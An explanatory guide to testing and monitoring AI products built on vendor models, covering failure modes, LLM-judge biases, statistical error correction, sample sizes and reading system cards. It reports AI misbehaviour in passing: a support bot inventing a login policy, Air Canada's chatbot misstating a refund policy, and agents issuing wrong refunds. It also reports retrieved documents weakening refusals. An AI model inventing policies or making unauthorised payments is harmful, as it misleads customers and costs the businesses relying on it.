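# Testing and monitoring AI products built on other companies' models, and checking vendors' claims

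## What has to be tested in an AI product, and who tests it

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. A few companies train these models and rent out access to them, and many more organisations use that access to run customer-service assistants, document search and drafting tools. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or a finished AI tool. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI product into use and is accountable to users for it.

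An AI product is awkward for the deployer to test because the deployer does not own the most important component, cannot look inside it, and may discover that the vendor has changed it. Users also never interact with the model alone. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine and the product to a car. The engine goes nowhere without wheels and steering, and a good engine does not make the brakes work.

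Take an invented online retailer. Its assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month, answers questions about returns from company documents, and can issue refunds of up to $200. A customer writes that a pair of boots has split after five weeks and asks for the money back. Before any reply appears, roughly this happens:

1. The interface, here a chat window on the retailer's site, passes the message to an input filter, which screens it for abuse, personal data and attempts at manipulation.
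2. The retailer's software searches a document store for passages about faulty goods. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
3. The software joins those passages to the conversation so far, a list of available tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation). It sends the bundle to the vendor's endpoint, the network address that accepts requests for the hosted model.
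4. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, say a refund of $85 on a particular order. The retailer's own software carries out the refund.
5. An output filter checks the result before the customer sees it.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists much the same parts. It recommends testing the whole product from the outside and then its components one by one, because a correct answer can hide a fault in an earlier step, such as a search that fetched irrelevant documents.

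### How each part can fail

A model's best-known fault is that it makes things up. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied by email that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI support bot that had made the policy up, and that users were soon talking of cancelling their subscriptions. A vendor can measure how often its model invents facts in general, but its test questions will not include one about Cursor's login rules. Some of the complaints were about the bot's human name, which was a separate fault in the interface.

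Changing a few lines of the system prompt can alter a product's behaviour without any change to the model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Tests of the underlying model alone would not have detected this change, because their results would have been the same before and after it.

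The simplest problem with a document store is that it can be out of date, so the retailer's assistant can quote last year's returns policy word for word. Less obviously, documents can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Documents with harmful answers explain only a little of this increase, because the rate was still 7.9% for the 94.7% of retrieved sets that contained no harmful answer. In one case, the model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

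Those models dated from 2024, and a single automated judge scored their responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a more controlled version on five small open models, choosing the documents themselves instead of using a search engine. Every model gave unsafe responses most often when a document contained the harmful answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three of the five models gave unsafe responses at about their usual rate or below it, and two stayed above it. Documents on unrelated, harmless subjects produced the safest behaviour of all. So the claim that harmless documents make a model unsafe holds for only some models. A shop's returns policies are also closer to the unrelated documents than to the dangerous ones, so the retailer probably faces less risk than, say, the owner of a chemistry library. But adding documents can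 also change how models rank. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the harmful answer. Deployers cannot assume that a vendor's safety score still holds once they add their own documents.

When a model can use tools, a mistake can result in a wrong payment, so it matters where the retailer sets its $200 refund limit. The model will usually follow a limit that is only in the system prompt, but refund software with a built-in limit will reject a $201 request whatever the model produces. Neither limit stops two $150 refunds on the same order unless someone has also written a check for that. Testing the bare model can't reveal any of this because it has no refund tool attached.

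Filters can have bugs like any other software. Early in 2026 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft 365, summarised emails that carried confidentiality labels, although customers had set up rules to prevent this. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let through items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, so a customer who had tested the rule with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work.

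### Why the same question can get different answers

Each request to an endpoint names a model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can put a new version behind the same name without telling customers. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint to help customers notice such changes. A pinned version is a dated model version that the vendor says it will keep serving unchanged until retirement. Without one, the model the retailer tested in March may have been replaced by April.

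Pinning does not make answers repeat, though. Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. At $T=1$ the assistant answers "yes" 73% of the time, and at $T=0.5$ 88% of the time. At $T=0$ the software picks the answer with the highest score, so in theory the answer never varies.

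In practice the output does vary, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies the changing load on the servers as the main reason nearly all endpoints give variable output. The retailer's customer may therefore get a different answer because the server was busier.

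Most of these differences are too small to matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible effects on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant effects between 0.2 and 0.8, where the next token was least certain. The choice of serving software can matter more. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only that software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

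Engineers know how to make the output repeat exactly, but the method is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling ten requests at a total of 845 tokens a second. An ordinary eleventh request raises the total to 931. If the eleventh request requires repeatable output, the total drops to about 415, which slows every other customer's request in the batch. A deployer should therefore expect variation and run each test case several times. A single run will probably miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand, and at the retailer's volume that fault will reach about 40 customers a month.

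### Who tests what

| Tester | Usually tests | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, with the vendor's own safeguards | Weights, training data, internal test results | The model, its safeguards, the serving software |
| Deployer | The product | Its own prompt, documents, tools, filters and conversation records; the model's outputs | Everything it built, and its choice of model and version |
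| Outside tester | The model or the product | Whatever the vendor or deployer grants, or whatever any customer sees | Nothing directly; it reports what it finds |

The vendor publishes its results in a model card or system card. Some cards include work by outsiders. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that OpenAI's cards cover evaluations by METR and Apollo, two organisations that test advanced models. Outside testing of products is newer than outside testing of models. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in tests of real applications.

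Outsiders may be unable to test much without a vendor's invitation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because their harmful questions would have violated the terms of service. Their findings therefore don't cover the hosted models a retailer would probably rent, so the retailer has to measure the effect of its documents itself. It should read the same terms before its staff start sending harmful prompts.

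The vendor, by contrast, knows the model far better than anyone else does, but it has never seen the retailer's returns policy and cannot judge whether an answer about the boots is right. If the deployer does not check that, probably no one will.

### Who answers for the result

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows where the responsibility can fall. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.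 The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He wrote that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

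On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its site over another, or have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but lost that point because it did not produce them. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

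Air Canada never described what kind of software the chatbot was, and Rivers's reasoning does not depend on it. Rivers also did not say how much testing would have amounted to reasonable care. Asking the chatbot about bereavement fares and comparing its reply with the bereavement page is a simple test that would have caught this error.

Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that the British Columbia small-claims ruling does not bind courts in England and Wales, though they would probably reason in a similar way. It lists the position of a third-party AI supplier among the open questions. The CMA, the British regulator, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible under consumer law for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. The business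 may have a claim against its vendor afterwards, depending on the contract, but the customer does not have to wait for that claim to be settled.

### The retailer's worst failures, and the order of the work

For the retailer's assistant, the worst plausible failures are these:

1. It states a returns policy that the retailer does not have, and customers buy on the strength of it.
2. It quotes the right policy and misapplies it, refusing a refund to which the customer has a legal right. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* describes this kind of error, and the CMA gives the example of an agent that overlooks an extended returns period.
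3. It pays refunds to people with no claim to them. If that happened in one conversation in a thousand, at $200 each, the cost would be $8,000 a month, and more once the wording that triggers a payment reached a public forum.
4. It shows one customer another customer's address or orders.
5. It receives a cancellation or a formal complaint and does not pass it to the staff who have to act on it.
6. It produces abusive or dangerous text under the retailer's name, such as advice to go on using a faulty heater.

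The vendor's own tests bear directly on the last of these and only loosely on the other five.

The retailer still begins with the vendor's evidence, because a model that does badly there is not worth testing further. Next it plans its own tests around the six failures and sets the pass marks before seeing any results. People then attack the finished product, trying to make it pay out money or leak information. If the product holds up, the retailer releases it, then watches the endpoint for unannounced changes and tests each new model version before approving the update. It also monitors real conversations, because customers will ask things nobody thought to test, and it turns the failures it finds there into new test cases.

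## Measuring a failure rate: scoring answers, sample size and error

Suppose the retailer asks its assistant 400 questions about returns and counts 12 wrong answers, a measured failure rate of 3%. If the questions resemble what customers ask, that rate implies 1,200 failures in its 40,000 conversations a month. Whoever scored the answers may have misjudged some of them, and a different 400 questions would have produced a different count. The retailer can estimate the size of both errors before relying on the 3%.

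### Fixed rules, people and LLM judges

A fixed rule is ordinary code that compares an output with a known right answer. It suits any failure that leaves a record. Code can read the refund log and check that no payment exceeded $200, search a reply for another customer's postcode, or confirm that a formal complaint opened a ticket for staff. Rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time, but they are unreliable for checking prose. A rule that looks for "28 days" will fail a correct reply that says "four weeks", and it will pass a reply that says "28 days, but not for boots" when the policy has no such exception. IMDA notes the same weakness with harmful content, which rules miss when it is paraphrased or uses alternate spellings.

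People can compare a reply with the policy and tell whether it would mislead a customer. But they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree with each other.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. It receives the question, the answer, written criteria and often the correct policy, then returns a verdict. It can score thousands of answers overnight. IMDA warns that judges can be inconsistent from run to run and can share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect, so it wants human experts to check a smaller sample.

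For the retailer, that means using a rule wherever one will do. People should score the replies that could hurt somebody and label the replies used to check the judge. The judge should score most of the prose, preferably by answering a narrow question. "Does this reply state a time limit that differs from the policy below?" is much easier to check than "Is this a good reply?"

### Known biases of LLM judges

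Most research on judges has them choose the better of two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models this way on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should pick the first position about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of 50% and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, missed by 19.2 points, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Small, cheap models tended to do worse, but price was not a reliable guide. GPT-5.4 missed by 8.3 points and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini by 1.3.

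Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so getting the same verdicts from a judge twice is weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

Formatting may sway AI judges more than the order of the answers does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Readability may not fully explain the preference, because two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred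 it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap is wide, though 30 pairs is a small sample.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether an answer's length affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (below 0.011 for every judge). Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding content, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded version by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both studies, so a difference in models cannot explain the results. More likely, one answer in an ordinary pair is better for some other reason and length rarely decides the verdict, whereas the answers in Soumik's pairs differed only in length. A deployer comparing a chatty and a terse version of the same reply has a pair like Soumik's.

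Judges may also favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports this tendency in models that judge images and text together. Soumik's first results on text were more mixed, and judges did not always prefer answers from their own model family. Using a judge from a different company than the product's model is a simple precaution.

Better instructions help some judges. Soumik combined written scoring criteria, step-by-step reasoning and a second verdict with the order of the answers reversed. If the two verdicts differed, Soumik recorded a tie. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

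The retailer's judge will mostly pass or fail one reply at a time, so the order of replies cannot affect it, but formatting and length still might. To find out, the retailer can take replies that people have failed, add bullets or padding without fixing the mistake, and see whether the judge starts to pass them.

### Checking a judge against human labels

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For the retailer the work would go like this:

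1. Write down what counts as a failure, with borderline examples.
2. Have two people label the same replies separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements by a procedure agreed in advance.
3. Run the judge on those replies at least three times.
4. Count its mistakes on the bad replies and on the good replies separately.
5. If anyone rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing the mistakes, check the new instructions on fresh labels.

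Say the retailer labels 250 replies and gets these counts:

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it a failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People call it acceptable | 6 | 194 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 40/50 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes, here 194/200 = 0.97.

Many evaluators report only the share of verdicts on which judge and people agree, and for rare failures that number is nearly worthless. If 4% of live replies are failures, this judge will agree with people about 96% of the time. So will a "judge" that passes everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

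$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The retailer's judge has a kappa of about 0.61 at that failure rate, and the one that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

Norman and colleagues want evaluators to report kappa as the headline measure of agreement. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, their judges had raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but chance can explain only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties. Kappa is still worth reporting, but deployers shouldn't expect such a large gap everywhere.

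A judge's published ranking doesn't replace this work. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. The retailer's question about returns policies is closer to what JudgeBench tests.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The retailer now runs its judge over 2,000 new replies, and the judge flags 120 of them, or 6%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some failures. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, the flagged rate $p$ should be

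$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term is the failures that the judge catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.77} \approx 3.9\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the retailer, it implies about 78 real failures among the 2,000 replies. The judge caught 62 of them and missed 16, and the other 58 flags were false alarms.

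Small errors in specificity move the answer a lot. If the true specificity were 0.95, the same 6% would mean a failure rate of 1.3%, and if it were 0.99, it would mean 6.3%. Two hundred labelled replies can't reliably tell those cases apart. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore give a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates:

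$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

$Se$ and $Sp$ are sensitivity and specificity, $n$ is the number of replies the judge scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable replies. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the procedure were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. Lee and colleagues also add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each labelled group, which makes the interval more accurate when samples are small.

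With that adjustment, the retailer's interval runs from 0% to 7.0%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity term, so labelling more acceptable replies would narrow the interval most. If the retailer labelled 1,000 acceptable replies and 100 failures and found the same error rates, the interval would run from 2.0% to 5.9%.

That is a lot of labelling for an imprecise estimate. If people had scored 1,100 randomly chosen replies without a judge and found the same 3.9%, the interval would have been about 2.8% to 5.0%. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge is better than human scoring alone for the same number of labels, assuming that judge runs cost nothing. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers is better only if the true rate lies between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where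 users vote between two anonymous chatbots, reached the range in which it would be better than human scoring, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

When failures are rare, the retailer can use the judge in a way that needs less human labelling. People read only the 120 flagged replies and discard the false alarms, which leaves about 62 confirmed failures. Dividing by the number of replies and by the judge's sensitivity gives 62/2,000/0.80, again 3.9%, with an interval of about 2.8% to 5.0%. This estimate is as precise as one from 1,100 random labels, but it requires only 120 readings plus the 50 known failures used to measure sensitivity.

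Those 50 failures are the weak point, because at a failure rate of 4% staff would have to read about 1,250 random replies to find them. In practice, they will take failures from complaints or write their own. These are likely to be more obvious than the average failure, so the judge will look more sensitive than it is and the retailer will underestimate its failure rate.

### When the correction becomes unstable

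The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 1.3 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.77, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

The formula can also return a negative rate. If the judge had flagged 2% of replies, with a specificity of 0.97, the result would be −1.3%. Reporting that as zero would be a mistake, because a negative result means that failures are too rare to measure with this judge, given its rate of false alarms.

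*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a corrected comparison can go wrong. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one sensitivity and one specificity for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and its 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better.

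Lee and colleagues argue that one set of labels can be used for different batches of answers, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology results don't meet that condition. The judge did better in mathematics, with J at 0.40 and 0.52, a difference within sampling error. But the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear 8.9-point lead there, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. This seems a strong reason to label fresh replies from each model, which the retailer will need to do when it compares an old model version with a new one.

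Fiedler got his best results from PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people score a random 500 of the 2,000 replies and find 4.4% failures, while the judge flags 6.8% of the same 500. The judge flags 6.0% of all 2,000, so the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average. PPI++ therefore lowers the human figure by a fraction of that 0.8-point difference. If this fraction, called the weight, is one half, the estimate is 4.4 − 0.4 = 4.0%. The weight falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. In biology, PPI++ put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

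### How many replies to test

Even with perfect scoring, a sample leaves uncertainty. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

It works poorly when failures are few, and with no failures at all it gives 0% ± 0, which is absurd. A simple fix is to add two imaginary failures and two imaginary passes before calculating. The retailer's 12 failures in 400 become 14 in 404, and the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. At 40,000 conversations a month, that is roughly 700 to 2,100 failures.

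If no test fails, there is an easier calculation. With a true failure rate of $r$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in $n$ independent tests bounds the rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

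| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Failures a month that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 2,400 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those sample sizes are sensible for finding common faults, but they cannot show that a fault is rare, as the first two rows of the table show. Even 3,000 tests without a failure would not rule out the $8,000 a month in wrongful refunds that the retailer fears. The pass marks determine how low the upper bound on the failure rate must be. The same arithmetic applies to an attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that produce a forbidden result.

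A single failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.16%, and the retailer would need about 4,700 tests with only that one failure to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses about a fifth of failures, so it may have missed some even if it finds none in 300 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 1% to 1%/0.80 = 1.25%, or 500 failures a month.

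### Repeated runs and near-duplicates

Because a model's answers vary, an assistant that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong for the next customer. If it answers correctly 95% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that eight customers in a row get a right answer is $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

Independence is a big assumption, though. An assistant that always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always fails the other 5% also averages 95%, but if it gets a question right once, it will get it right all eight times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that when failures are confined to a fixed group of tasks, a deployer's engineers can identify those tasks and fix the failures or send those customers to staff. They can't do this if different tasks fail each time.

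Telling the two assistants apart takes more than one run, but five are enough. On a set of 200 questions, the assistant with fixed failures would get the same 190 right and the same 10 wrong in every run. The one with random failures would get about 155 questions right in all five runs and give a mixture of right and wrong answers to nearly all the rest.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, with more than 500 benchmark runs in total. The same agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary, and newer models may do better. In a result close to the retailer's business, wrong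 charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The researchers found this by reading full transcripts, since the final scores did not show it. They also found errors in τ-bench's answer key, so some agents had lost marks for correct work.

Repeated runs are no substitute for more questions. Ten runs of 30 questions produce 300 results from only 30 situations, and the rule of three requires independent tests. Near-duplicate questions cause the same problem. If someone writes 30 questions about returns and has a model reword each one ten ways, an assistant will probably pass or fail all ten versions of the question about split boots, depending on whether it interprets the policy correctly.

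Survey statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of versions of each question and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same question. With $n = 300$, $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the set is equivalent to about 55 independent tests. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 tests were treated as independent. A run with no failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because every result is the same. It is therefore safer to count only the 30 distinct questions, which gives a bound of about 10%.

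The retailer should still include reworded questions. The Princeton comment reports that agents often coped with a failed connection but went wrong when someone phrased the same request differently. When the retailer calculates the interval, it should count all versions of a question as one item.

### Accuracy on the test set and accuracy beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, gives this distinction formal names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained. If the retailer ran the same 400 questions a hundred times, it would know almost exactly how the assistant does on those 400, but it needs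 the generalized figure because its customers will ask other questions.

The NIST team tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Intervals for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider set of questions a benchmark represents, were wider than those for accuracy on the benchmark itself because they include the uncertainty from which questions were selected. As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. In such a case, a vendor could truthfully claim that its model beat another on the benchmark, but a customer might have no good reason to expect it to do better on similar questions.

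NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual calculation (average the scores, then divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions) gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. Running each question more times narrows the interval somewhat. The team's preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, narrows it further by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. This method requires more assumptions about the data but offers ways to check some of them. For one product and a few hundred questions, the usual calculation is probably enough.

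The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table problems than on the arguments, and the table problems differed more from each other. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to what the models found difficult, so picking out "hard" test questions by eye may be unreliable.

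### What NIST asks evaluators to report

A companion document, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run and report automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's July 2026 guide still linked to the draft. Deployers should treat it as provisional and check whether a final version has replaced it. The practices are voluntary in either version, and NIST names deployers among the intended readers.

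Under the draft, evaluators should quantify their uncertainty, which has two identified sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. They should also share evaluation details, consider publishing results for each item as well as the average, and qualify their claims. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. In their comment on the draft, the Princeton researchers say evaluators should also report variation between runs, the worst outcomes, and whether the product will act alone or assist a person. They give the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to help an employee but not to replace one.

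Under those practices, the retailer would have to replace "97% accurate" with a fuller report, such as "12 wrong answers to 400 distinct questions drawn from March's conversations, one run each, scored by two people, with a 95% interval for the failure rate of 1.7% to 5.2%". It would also attach the 12 wrong answers, because the failure rate gives equal weight to an answer that costs a customer $5 and one that tells her to keep using a faulty heater.

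## Reading a vendor's model card or system card

The retailer usually reads the model card or system card first when it chooses a model, but vendors seldom report their results fully in these documents.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card as a page or two about a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. The card would list the model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, later adopted model cards. The format fits general-purpose models less well. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) points out that the original template has no dedicated place for safety tests and does not require developers to give the benchmark, prompt and scoring rule behind each claimed ability.

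Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises throughout the chain from data to model to product. They count 22 such cards from Meta, mostly about how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models are narrower than the name suggests, because they don't go beyond the vendor's own safeguards.

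### A procedure for reading a card

The retailer should start by checking that the card describes the model it would rent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* covered a system in which a router passed each ChatGPT question to one of several models. Customers who built their own products rented individual models instead, including a small, fast one called gpt-5-thinking-nano. The card concentrated on two larger models and covered the others in an appendix, so a company that rented the small one and read only the main results would have been reading about other models.

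Safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. According to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has protections on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public, while Mythos is available to approved organisations. In the card for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic describes a safeguard that passes requests for help building advanced language models to an Opus model. Questions about ordinary products such as boots won't trigger it, but the model named in a request is not always the one that answers.

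Some cards make sense only alongside older ones, so the retailer has to collect all the earlier cards too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for GPT-5.2, calls the approach to safety "largely the same" as in two previous cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model from the one in its title.

A company that builds on a vendor's model should save a dated copy of each card, because vendors edit them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the company replaced one set of benchmark scores and corrected its account of which part of that benchmark it had trained on. A card can also lag behind the model. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 but published the safety results on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

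The next job is to sort the card's statements into measurements, judgements and promises:

- A measurement has a number and a test behind it. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).
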